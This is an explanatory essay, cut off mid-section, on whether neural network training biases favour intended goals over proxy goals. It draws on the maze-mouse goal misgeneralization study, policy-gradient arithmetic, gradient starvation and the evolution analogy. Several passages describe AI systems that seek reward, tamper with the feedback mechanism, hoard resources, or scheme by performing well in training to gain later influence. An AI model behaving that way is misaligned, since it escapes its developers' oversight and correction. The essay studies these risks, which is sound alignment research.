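# Do the inductive biases of neural network training push against proxy goals?

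## Proxy goals, inductive bias and the question between them

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. This process can produce an agent with a proxy goal, which earns about as much reward in training as the goal the designers intended but leads to different behaviour in some situations that training did not include. AI safety researchers disagree about how often to expect this. Some think that reinforcement routinely produces proxy goals. Others reply that neural networks tend toward certain solutions, especially simple ones, and that this inductive bias works against proxy goals.

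### A mouse, a maze and three goals

One small experiment illustrates most of the vocabulary. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to steer a cartoon mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network receives an image of the maze and returns a move. A rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does is called a policy. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the policy scores well. A program generates the mazes at random, so memorising one route helps the mouse very little.

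The reward could be the one that *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) used in similar mazes: +1 for the move that reaches the goal object, −0.1 for every other move, and a cut-off at 200 moves. A mouse that reaches the object on its sixth move totals 0.5, while one that wanders and reaches it on its twentieth totals −0.9. These numbers are the only information the network gets about what the designers want.

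The training distribution is the set of mazes that the program can draw, together with how often it draws each. In the version discussed here, the cheese was always at the top right during training, within a five-by-five region of squares according to Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), who later studied the internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The test changed only the cheese's location, which could be anywhere in the maze. A change like this between the situations in training and those that come after is called a distribution shift.

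What had the mouse learned to do? Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, gives three goals that would all have served it in training:

| Goal | Cheese in the top-right region (training) | Cheese somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Get the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese |
| (b) Go to the top-right corner; once there, get the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Heads for the corner, past the cheese if need be |
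| (c) Get the cheese if it is in the top-right corner; otherwise avoid it | Goes to the cheese | Keeps away from the cheese |

Goal (a) is the intended goal, and the other two are proxy goals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns over the training distribution. If two policies make the same moves in every training maze, they have the same $J$, and further training on those mazes cannot reward one more than the other. The two policies behave differently only in a distinguishing situation, where pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. Any maze with the cheese outside the top-right region is a distinguishing situation, and the training distribution contains no such mazes.

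For goal (b) the tie is only approximate. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which joins any two squares by a single route, so a mouse heading for the corner will sometimes enter the region by the wrong branch and have to double back for the cheese, which slightly reduces its reward. This loss seems not to matter much, since Langosco and colleagues found that agents still favoured the corner as the region grew and the tie became less exact.

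*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an early treatment of the problem, gives a purer case. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The agent's experience contains a clue, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training selects agents by their behaviour, which is the same for both.

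### What breaks the tie

Training still produces some policy. The mouse often ran past the cheese to the corner. Mini and colleagues found that the same network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, so Kokotajlo's summary that it learned goal (b) is too simple. Reward could not have determined which goal the mouse pursued, so something else did.

Inductive bias is whatever leads a training method to one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. In their survey of research on it, Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. They divide biases into representational ones, which concern the form a solution can take, and procedural ones, which concern how the learner searches. In the mouse's network, possible sources of bias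 include the convolutional layers, which process the image patch by patch, and the rule that updates the weights.

The most discussed bias in this debate is simplicity bias, a lean toward solutions that are simple by some stated measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* predicts that nearly every training method will have one. It may come from an explicit penalty on complicated settings of the weights, or implicitly from the architecture. The choice of measure matters because networks don't compute in English. "Get the cheese" is the shortest of the three goals in English, but it may not be the simplest for the network.

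Chance can also affect which goal a network learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of one network's weights that both do well in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Inductive biases and random effects, such as the starting weights, determine which setting training reaches. However, Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several random starts, so chance probably explains little about why the mouse behaves as it does.

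### What it means for a network to have a goal

In this debate, saying that an agent has a goal means describing its behaviour in a way that predicts its choices in new situations. A network with a few million weights can have a goal in this sense even if it does not want cheese, or anything else. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. They do not require an inner representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. Kokotajlo notes that "goals" in the forecast is shorthand for behavioural goals and principles.

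Langosco and colleagues turn this into a test. Take the path $\tau$ that the mouse follows in a new maze and ask how probable it is under two hypotheses. One is that the mouse is an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. The other is that it is a "device", a fixed policy $d$ that optimises nothing:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

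Here $\eta$ is the weight that each reward function or device has before the path is observed. If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average and the mouse still earns little reward, they call the result goal misgeneralization, meaning competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. Bayes' rule then indicates which reward functions fit the path best. Because the definition requires competence, it excludes cases where the agent simply breaks down. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, and there is no point in asking what goal it was pursuing.

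A behavioural description of an agent's goal could still be empty if the agent behaved erratically outside training, as one might reasonably expect. Brown and Young tested this with 108 maze agents, each trained to reach one kind of object or two kinds in succession. They offered every agent pairs of objects, many of which it had never encountered. They gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the probability that an agent would choose A over B as $\sigma(s_A-s_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter about 90 percent of the time, although the training had not required consistent preferences between objects. At least for these toy agents, describing behaviour in terms of goals has some predictive value.

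### Intended goal, proxy goal or reward-seeking

Besides the intended goal or a proxy, an agent might learn to pursue reward, or a high score from the grader, as an end in itself. Suppose the maze had a lever that added a point to the score each time the mouse pulled it. A mouse that wanted the cheese would ignore the lever, as would one that wanted to reach the corner, but a reward-seeking mouse would keep pulling it. The network in the mouse experiment presumably had no notion of a score that it could pursue, but a language model that has read about how developers train language models might have one. The main argument for expecting such a model to seek reward, given by Kokotajlo, is that an agent that aims at anything other than reward will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will correct it each time.

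Perfectly accurate feedback does not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns to answer questions from labels that are always correct. The system may learn to give the correct answer, or it may learn to give the answer the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training distribution, but they give different answers to questions the engineer would get wrong. The second policy closely resembles reward-seeking.

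Dividing the possibilities into three rivals is a simplification. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, places reward-seekers in a wider family of systems that seek influence over later behaviour or something close to the cause of that influence. It distinguishes this family from "kludges" and "schemers". Kludges are bundles of more distant motives that together score well, so they are roughly collections of proxy goals. Schemers perform well in training to gain influence that they want for some further purpose, and they don't fit comfortably under any of the three headings. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that these distinctions matter even when systems behave the same way in training, because their motives affect what they do once deployed, when the outcomes can be radically different.

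The word "proxy" also has a second use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a flawed objective that a developer or user gives to a system, and calls the resulting problem goal misspecification. A proxy goal like the one in the maze example does not require a flawed objective, since the mouse was rewarded for cheese, as intended.

Because there are three rivals, an argument against one does not establish either of the others. If inductive biases do work against proxy goals, they might favor either the intended goal or reward-seeking, and only the first would be very good news.

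### One sentence in a forecast

Kokotajlo wrote the forecast in April 2025 to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It concerns Agent-3, an imagined AI agent able to do the work of a research engineer, whose makers train it on a great variety of tasks with almost entirely automated scoring. The forecast lists six hypotheses about the goals that Agent-3 would have:

1. the goals in the written specification that its developers train it on;
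2. the goals that the developers actually had in mind, where these differ from what they wrote;
3. an unintended version of either;
4. reward, or a high score on the training metric;
5. proxies, together with goals such as knowledge, resources or power that help with almost any task;
6. something else, for instance a character absorbed from science fiction.

An agent might also have a mixture of goals, weighing several against each other or pursuing different ones in different circumstances.

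All three people who assigned probabilities to the listed hypotheses gave the fifth at least even odds. For example, if Agent-3 had played thousands of computer games early in its training, it might have acquired a drive to make score counters go up. A shiny counter in its office chat program would then distract it from work, even if it knew that the number no longer had anything to do with its training. The objection to this hypothesis is a single sentence: "inductive biases might point against proxies." Kokotajlo does not say which biases, or what they would point toward instead. *What goals will AIs have?*, an earlier version on the forum LessWrong, has the same sentence without further explanation.

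That sentence is odd where it stands, because a few paragraphs earlier Kokotajlo attributes the mouse's preference for the corner to inductive biases, saying the network must have found that concept simpler, more salient or otherwise easier to learn as a goal. Under the fourth hypothesis, the forecast also suggests that training may find some proxies simpler than reward-seeking. The same document therefore uses inductive bias to explain a proxy goal, to favour proxies over reward-seeking, and to argue against proxies. These uses need not contradict each other, since a bias can favour one proxy and not another, but they show that citing inductive bias is not enough to tell us whether to expect proxy goals. The forecast's summary makes a more definite case against proxies. It questions why training would produce them rather than the intended or written goals, which would also earn high reward.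 That is a fair question, and an inductive bias toward intended goals would settle it in their favour.

### Which way, and how strongly

The objection raises two questions, and evidence on one may not bear on the other. The first is which way the biases push. Langosco and colleagues already hold that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on whether inductive biases prime a model to learn a proxy, so both sides agree that the biases matter but not on their direction. The direction also can't be the same for every proxy. Goals (b) and (c) both fitted the mouse's training, but corner-seeking appeared, while neither Langosco and colleagues nor Mini and colleagues report a mouse that shunned cheese outside the corner. For the objection to hold in general, the biases would have to favor the intended goal over even the proxy that is easiest for the network to learn.

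The other question is how strong the bias is against the training signal, and it arises as soon as training contains some distinguishing situations. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Say that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $n$ training episodes are distinguishing situations, and that the proxy costs the agent $\Delta$ in each. Over the whole of training its regret comes to $n\varepsilon\Delta$. If $B$ stands for the bias in favour of the proxy, in the same units, then very roughly the proxy survives when

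$$B > n\,\varepsilon\,\Delta$$

Real training is not this simple, partly because the order of events matters. Brown and Young found that preferences from an early stage of training can outlast a later stage in which they serve no purpose. Still, the inequality shows when each question matters. In the original mazes $\varepsilon$ was zero, so the outcome depended only on the sign of $B$. Once the designers scatter some of the cheese, a bias toward the corner has to be large to survive, and more varied training will remove a small one.

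But designers cannot always add training examples that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes questions that are too difficult for humans to evaluate and therefore cannot be included in the training set. If an honest system and one that imitates its evaluators would differ only on those questions, $\varepsilon$ stays at zero however long training lasts, and inductive bias or chance determines which system training produces.

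## The case that reinforcement produces proxy goals

The argument that reinforcement produces proxy goals starts from how a training algorithm uses reward to change a network's weights. The change does not depend on why an action earned reward, so the algorithm strengthens responses to anything that was present when the reward came.

### One policy-gradient update

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze mouse with Proximal Policy Optimization, which belongs to a family of algorithms known as policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE is the simplest member of the family. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, gives each available action a probability. In state $s$ the agent draws an action $a$ according to those probabilities and plays on to the end of the episode. The algorithm adds up the reward from that point on, which gives the return $G$, and changes the weights by

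$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient term has one entry for each weight, which measures how fast the log-probability of the action rises as that weight increases. A positive return therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative return makes it less likely. Most versions first subtract an estimate of the average return from $G$, so that an action becomes more likely only if its return was higher than that estimate. The algorithm repeats the calculation for every action in the episode.

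Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions deserve the reward, and this solution to it is crude. $G$ is a single number, and the gradient term depends on the network and on what the agent observed, not on the rule that produced the reward. If the mouse goes up and to the right and gets the cheese, the update strengthens every connection that favoured going that way, whether the connection responds to the cheese, the corner or an incidental feature of the image.

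People often put this as "reward strengthens the computations that led to it". Turner (2022) originally wrote something similar in *Reward is not the optimization target*, but later withdrew it because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. The update strengthens whatever would have made the rewarded action more likely, even if it played no part in producing that action. For example, an untrained mouse makes its first moves more or less at random. No computation about corners or cheese led to those moves, but the update can begin to build one.

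### Two features that always appear together

Suppose the mouse only has to decide whether to enter a certain passage. The network represents that the passage leads to the corner with strength $x_1$ and that it leads to the cheese with strength $x_2$. The weighted sum of these strengths is the logit, $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the mouse enters with probability $p=\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In every training maze, $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$. The return is 1 for entering and 0 for staying out.

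When the mouse enters, the update is

$$\Delta w_1 = 3\eta(1-p), \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta(1-p)$$

The weights don't change when the agent stays out. (A penalty for staying out would change the size of the updates but not their ratio.) If the weights start at zero, $w_1$ is therefore always three times $w_2$. The corner's contribution to the logit, $w_1x_1$, is nine times the cheese's, or nine tenths of the total, because a feature's strength counts once when the algorithm updates the weight and again when the network computes the logit.

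If training stops when the logit reaches 5, the mouse enters 99 percent of the time, and the weights are 1.5 for the corner and 0.5 for the cheese. With the corner but no cheese, the logit is 4.5 and the mouse still enters 99 percent of the time. With the cheese but no corner, the logit is 0.5 and the mouse enters only 62 percent of the time. If the passage leads to the corner but away from the cheese, so that $x_2=-1$, the logit is 4 and the mouse heads for the corner 98 percent of the time, even though every reward in training was for cheese.

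The mouse learned to go to the corner because the example made the corner the stronger feature. With the strengths swapped, the same arithmetic would produce a mouse that follows the cheese. Credit assignment amplifies a feature's advantage, here from 3:1 to 9:1, but which feature has the advantage depends on the network's inductive biases.

The starting weights also matter, because every update moves the weights in the same three-to-one direction and preserves any other difference between them. If earlier training had left $w_2$ at 4, the final weights would be 0.3 and 4.1, and the mouse would nearly always choose the cheese over the corner. A network that starts with a preference for the intended goal can therefore keep it, even if the proxy is the stronger feature.

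### Gradient starvation

Both updates contain the factor $1-p$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 by the time the logit reaches 5. The mouse is then doing so well that further training barely changes the weights, and the cheese weight stays near 0.5. Without the corner, training to the same logit would have raised the cheese weight to 5. The table shows the results for corners of different strengths, with $x_2=1$ and training stopped at a logit of 5.

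| Strength of the corner, $x_1$ | Corner's share of the logit | Chance of entering for the cheese alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 92% |
| 2 | 80% | 73% |
| 3 | 90% | 62% |

All four mice do equally well in training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this kind of effect. It found that when one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only a fraction $\lambda$ of them, the frequent feature deprives the rarer one of gradient and slows its learning.

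Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a definition in terms of strength. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker whenever the training data couple them in a certain way. The proof is for networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of the weights, trained to sort examples into two classes with the standard cross-entropy loss. Their "features" are directions along which the training data vary, so a corner and a cheese that always appear together in a fixed ratio would strictly be one feature. The theorem covers the more realistic situation in which the two partly vary on their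 own.

Their simplest experiment used points on a plane, in two classes that a curved boundary would separate well. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could also separate the classes, though only by a narrow margin. A network with 500 hidden units then relied on the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training didn't help, and neither did a different optimiser, a different architecture or several common forms of regularisation. A penalty on the size of the network's outputs did help, because it held back the strong feature and let the weak one grow. Starvation thus results from a particular training objective, which designers can change.

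These results concern supervised learning, in which the network sees the right answer every time, but starvation should also occur in reinforcement learning once reward is high. In the maze example, the policy-gradient update averaged over the mouse's choices is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which also vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. Reinforcement may make starvation worse, because an agent's behaviour determines what it learns from. A mouse that always goes straight to the corner rarely finds out what happens elsewhere. However, the theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and starvation is not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues note that it can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is still reliable after training.

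### From features to goals

A policy can respond to a corner without having a goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, focus on policies that plan, meaning they consistently choose behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. For such a policy, $x_1$ and $x_2$ could describe a predicted outcome instead of the current image, and the weights would then determine which plans it prefers. If the policy ranks outcomes wrongly, better predictions only make it pursue the wrong outcome more competently. Ngo and colleagues left open how far existing networks plan in this way, but expected planning to become much more common.

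Their main heuristic is that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. The correlation need not be perfect, because the policy may learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it doesn't pay. They describe three routes by which an unintended goal could come to correlate with reward:

- **Consistent errors in the reward.** Human supervisors sometimes reward an answer because of a false belief. If this happens across many tasks, a policy may learn to be as convincing as possible, which earns more than telling the truth.
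- **Fixation on the feedback mechanism.** A policy may learn to pursue the number that the supervisor records. This can happen even if the reward function is flawless, because interfering with the mechanism can earn a high reward under any reward function.
- **Spurious correlations.** Some feature of the environment happens to accompany reward in training, as the corner did in the maze.

When the reward contains consistent errors, the unintended goal earns more than the intended one, so training favours it even without an inductive bias towards it. Fixation on the feedback mechanism is reward-seeking. Only spurious correlations can produce a proxy goal of the mouse's kind, and here the heuristic gives at best a tie between the proxy and the intended goal, since with accurate rewards the intended goal correlates with reward too. Ngo and colleagues appeal to simplicity to break the tie. They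 argue that a policy may well learn a spurious goal if that goal accounts for the rewards in a simple way. Training selects for simple goals, "but not necessarily desirable ones". They make the same point against the hope that a very capable model will understand and adopt what its developers wanted, because the model does not choose its own goals.

More varied training should break many spurious correlations, as Ngo and colleagues accept. For example, a preference for the top right wouldn't help an agent work on a spreadsheet. But they suggest that the correlation between acquiring resources and reward might survive, since many real-world tasks require an agent to get money, materials or something else it can use.

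The two-feature arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an agent practises ten tasks equally often. Each task has its own feature that marks success, and all ten share a feature for having acquired resources. The shared feature gets an update from all ten tasks, and each of the others from only one. If every feature has strength 1 wherever it appears, the shared weight grows ten times as large as each of the others and supplies 10/11 of the logit in every task. With a hundred tasks the share would be 100/101, so in this example more variety makes the proxy more dominant.

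This calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is in two ways. It assumes that the ten intended goals have nothing in common, but a developer may intend the same goal in every task, such as following the user's instructions, and a feature for that goal would also appear in every task. It also ignores the reward an agent would lose by hoarding. An agent that valued resources for their own sake would sometimes keep collecting them when it should be finishing the task, whereas one that valued them only as a means would stop once it had enough. The proxy is therefore most likely to survive in tasks that end before the two agents would behave differently.

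### When a proxy is easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves and fails in new environments. The training environment must also allow a proxy goal, because otherwise an agent that earned high reward during training would have only the intended goal to pursue.

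Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost every real-world problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. The variety that makes an agent capable doesn't prevent it from learning a proxy goal. If the cheese is always in the same place, even thousands of maze layouts won't include a situation that distinguishes the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching that place.

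The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could meet both and still learn the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn a proxy instead because the proxy is often easier to learn. Its features may be simpler, or the network's inductive biases may favour them in some other way. In the worked example, this would mean a larger $x_1$.

The other reason is density, meaning that the proxy gives the agent usable information more often than the intended objective does. Their example is that eating rich food happens daily and is easy to recognise, whereas the number of one's descendants takes a lifetime or more to determine. Density could matter in policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese in six moves. REINFORCE credits all six actions with the reward, so a feature that was active throughout gets six updates,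 and one that was active only on the last move gets one. A feature like "the corner is that way" can guide every step, while "the cheese is right in front of me" applies only at the end.

Dense proxies can also be useful. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work that found that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. If so, selection for the true reward can favour an agent that doesn't pursue it directly. A mouse that worked out how to maximise its total reward before every decision might be slower and make more mistakes than one that ran for the corner.

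### Why not reward itself?

Turner's essay argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce an agent that wants reward. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the update mostly strengthens the computations that recognise and handle rubbish. Reward doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. Turner questions why, if the room is blue, we would expect the robot to come to care about the button but not about blue walls.

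Training selects for reward, but that selection alone does not favor reward-seeking over other aims that earn the same reward. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to find the best possible policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of every state and passes the value of a distant reward back through the table until the agent goes to collect it. Policy-gradient training on a large problem has no such guarantee, because it updates only on actions the agent has taken. A mouse that never touches the score-raising lever in the earlier example never receives an update in favour of touching it, however much reward the lever would give. This weakens Kokotajlo's argument that training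 will correct any agent that aims at something other than reward, because correction requires the agent to happen to try the higher-reward behaviour now and then. An agent that already cares about something else may also avoid the lever deliberately, if it can foresee that pulling it would change what it cares about.

Turner concludes that an agent will probably come to value something that has correlated with reward in the past before it could value reward itself. That supports proxy goals over reward-seeking, but it doesn't favour them over the intended goal, which also correlates with reward. In Turner's main example, a robot ends up wanting to put the rubbish away, as its trainer hoped.

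Turner has since given up one part of the case. The essay assumed that an agent learns about reward only after it has formed other values, as people usually do. In a follow-up on the personal website TurnTrout, Turner acknowledges that language models learn the concept of reward from text before any reinforcement begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement can strengthen. This removes a reason to think that proxy goals must form before reward-seeking does. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022 but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement won't produce it spontaneously.

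### The analogy with human evolution

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but people want things like food and love, and few try to maximise their number of descendants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the comparison as a warning against the intuition that selecting for friendly responses will produce a friendly AI.

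Soares gave the main example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. In the ancestral environment, a taste for sweet and fatty things led people to eat healthily. Then people invented fast food and Oreos. With better technology, a small gap between what humans pursued and what had helped them became a large one. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book as also claiming that someone who knows how a mind was selected or trained can infer little about what it will want outside those conditions. For example, someone who knew only that humans had evolved would have had a hard time predicting sucralose.

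The AI researcher Quintin Pope had answered earlier versions of the analogy two years before. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that "Evolution gave us a learning process" and then biased that process toward what was useful at the time, rather than giving people their values directly. Genes build a brain with certain reward circuits, and the brain does the rest of the learning during a lifetime. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Nothing in the brain's reward circuits refers to genetic fitness, and evolution doesn't correct a child who starts to learn the wrong thing.

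Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs, in which similar learners developed in different environments and turned out differently. The same mouse trained in one set of mazes and then ran in others, but a modern person with a weakness for ice cream never trained on the savannah, so the two cases are not alike.

This is a strong reply to the food example. Ice cream does trigger the circuits that reward eating, so training on those rewards should teach people to want it. The mismatch is between the circuits and genetic fitness. In AI terms, this is more like a designer writing a flawed reward function and training a new agent on it than like an agent learning the wrong goal from an accurate one. The food example therefore illustrates Ngo and colleagues' point about consistent errors in the reward better than it illustrates spurious correlations.

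The reply is weaker if we treat the genome as the thing that evolution trained. Selection in one environment produced the genes for a liking for sugar, and those genes now operate in a different environment. The genome acquired a proxy for fitness, and the proxy diverged from fitness when conditions changed. How relevant this is to neural networks depends on how closely selection on genomes resembles gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training.

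Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list large differences between natural selection and gradient descent in the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025). Natural selection can store only about 750 megabytes in DNA and adds a handful of bits per generation, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts each of a network's billions of weights. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly. In their example, our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve that.

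They mean this as a reason not to expect AI systems to become sincerely friendly, but it also bears on proxy goals. Caring about friends is a proxy for fitness, and on this account pressure for simplicity produced it. If gradient descent applies less of that pressure, it might be less likely to produce either crude proxies or sincere friends. We can't tell from the human case which effect would be larger.

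Pope also concludes that evolution provides no evidence about how AI systems will generalise. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that such a strict standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, by another critic of the book, argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than natural selection. A breeder can watch for unwanted traits and change what to select for, but only if those traits appear in the kennel.

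Part of the analogy still holds despite all of this. As a comment under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* points out, selection always favours everything that is locally equivalent to the intended criterion, so evolution had no way to select for fitness itself as opposed to the particular things that went along with it. This argument doesn't depend on genomes or brains, and the example of the corner and the cheese illustrates it with two weights. Human evolution is a real case in which strong selection for an outcome produced capable agents that mostly aim at other things, which shows that this can happen. But one case involving a very different kind of learner is weak evidence about how often it will happen in neural networks.

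## The case that inductive biases disfavour proxy goals

No single text develops this case in full. Kokotajlo's forecast covers it in one sentence. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), but they argue mainly against scheming and leave a detailed treatment of inductive biases to a later post. Joe Carlsmith's long report on whether training will produce schemers, *Scheming AIs* (2023), works through many of the relevant considerations but does not try to show that the biases disfavour proxy goals.

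The strongest version of the case therefore has to borrow arguments that people made for other purposes. Four seem worth taking seriously: one goal takes less to describe than many proxies, a pretrained network already has a concept of the intended goal, the usual reason for expecting wrong goals would also predict that networks never generalise, and a bias towards simplicity should remove goals that are only a roundabout way to get reward.

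### One goal for a thousand tasks

Suppose that an agent trains on 1,000 kinds of task, and that in each of them some local feature correlates with reward, such as the top-right corner in the mazes, a green tick in the coding exercises, or length in the essays. The agent could learn a separate proxy for each task. If each proxy takes 20 bits to specify, which is enough to pick out one feature from about a million, the whole collection takes 20,000 bits. Alternatively, the agent could learn one goal that covers every task, such as doing what the user asked for. This goal is more complicated, so suppose it takes 300 bits. It is then fifteen times as long as any one proxy, but 19,700 bits shorter than all of them together.

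How much this matters depends on how strongly training favours short solutions. A common idealisation gives each solution that fits the training data a probability proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves its probability. On that assumption, the single goal is $2^{19,700}$ times as likely as the collection. What counts as simple for a real network may be quite different, but this ratio is so large that a much weaker bias could still favour the single goal.

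The two options take the same number of bits at 15 tasks. With only one task, the proxy takes far fewer, at 20 bits against 300. The compression argument therefore predicts that an agent trained only on mazes could well learn to go to the corner, so the mouse isn't evidence against it. The argument is about agents with broad training, which are also the ones people worry about most.

Ngo and colleagues provide some support for this case, though they are arguing for a different conclusion. They suggest that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent, so "follow instructions" could be simpler than "follow instructions in English". Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which would not be expected if it had learned only a collection of narrow habits.

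However, the example omits the information needed to apply the goal to each task. An agent can't work out which way to turn in a maze from "do what the user asked for" alone. If the network needs $c$ further bits per task, the total becomes $300 + 1{,}000c$, and the advantage disappears once $c$ reaches 19.7. A model that can already plan may need almost no extra bits, because it can use the same planning machinery for every task. A small network that has to learn how to do each task separately may need many.

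Belrose and Pope cite Beren Millidge's argument that keeping a goal separate from the machinery that achieves it is inefficient, because the network must retain information irrelevant to its current goal and give up the benefits of specialising. They use this to argue that networks won't contain a neat inner goal, whether right or wrong. On their view, a trained network is a bundle of habits that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not find it convenient to describe the bundle as a goal. This adds to the compression argument's problems, because that argument needs something like a single goal to replace the bundle. Someone who wants to show that inductive biases disfavour proxy goals therefore can't comfortably use both arguments.

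The more serious problem is that the intended goal isn't the only one that can cover every task. If nearly every task displays a number that rises with success, as in Kokotajlo's example of the score counter, then "make the number go up" fits nearly all of them. If specifying that goal takes 50 bits, it is 250 bits shorter than the intended goal, so the same argument that favoured the intended goal over a thousand narrow proxies now favours this broad proxy over the intended goal.

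The broad proxy doesn't have to fit every task. If each exception takes 20 bits, a score-raising goal with $k$ exceptions takes $50 + 20k$ bits, which is less than 300 as long as $k$ is no more than 12. The intended goal would be the shorter solution only if at least 13 of the 1,000 tasks lacked a counter or had a misleading one.

These lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example suggests that compression works against narrow proxies much more clearly than it does against broad ones. Ngo and colleagues' point about restrictions has the same limitation. "Acquire resources" has fewer restrictions than "acquire the resources this task needs, then stop", so a preference for unrestricted goals could favour hoarding.

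An example in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* shows how a preference for simplicity can favour the less useful rule, at least for a while. A tree-harvesting agent first learned to chop trees regardless of how many were left. Only with further training did it learn the more complicated rule of chopping when more than six remained. The piece suggests that agents tend to learn the simpler of several goals. If so, this tendency disfavours a proxy goal only when the intended goal is simpler.

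### Pointing to a concept the network already has

In the compression example, the intended goal took 300 bits on the assumption that the network had to build the concept from nothing. But by the time reinforcement begins, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text and probably already represents honesty, helpfulness, instructions and much else. Reinforcement may only have to connect one of these representations to whatever steers the model's behaviour.

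If the rewards are accurate, the intended goal correlates with reward at least as well as any proxy. If that goal is also easy to learn, it is unclear why training would produce a different one.

Carlsmith gives a rough upper limit on how many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) a model needs to represent a concept like honesty. He supposes that a model has a trillion parameters, that it uses at most 1 percent of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Honesty would then take up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

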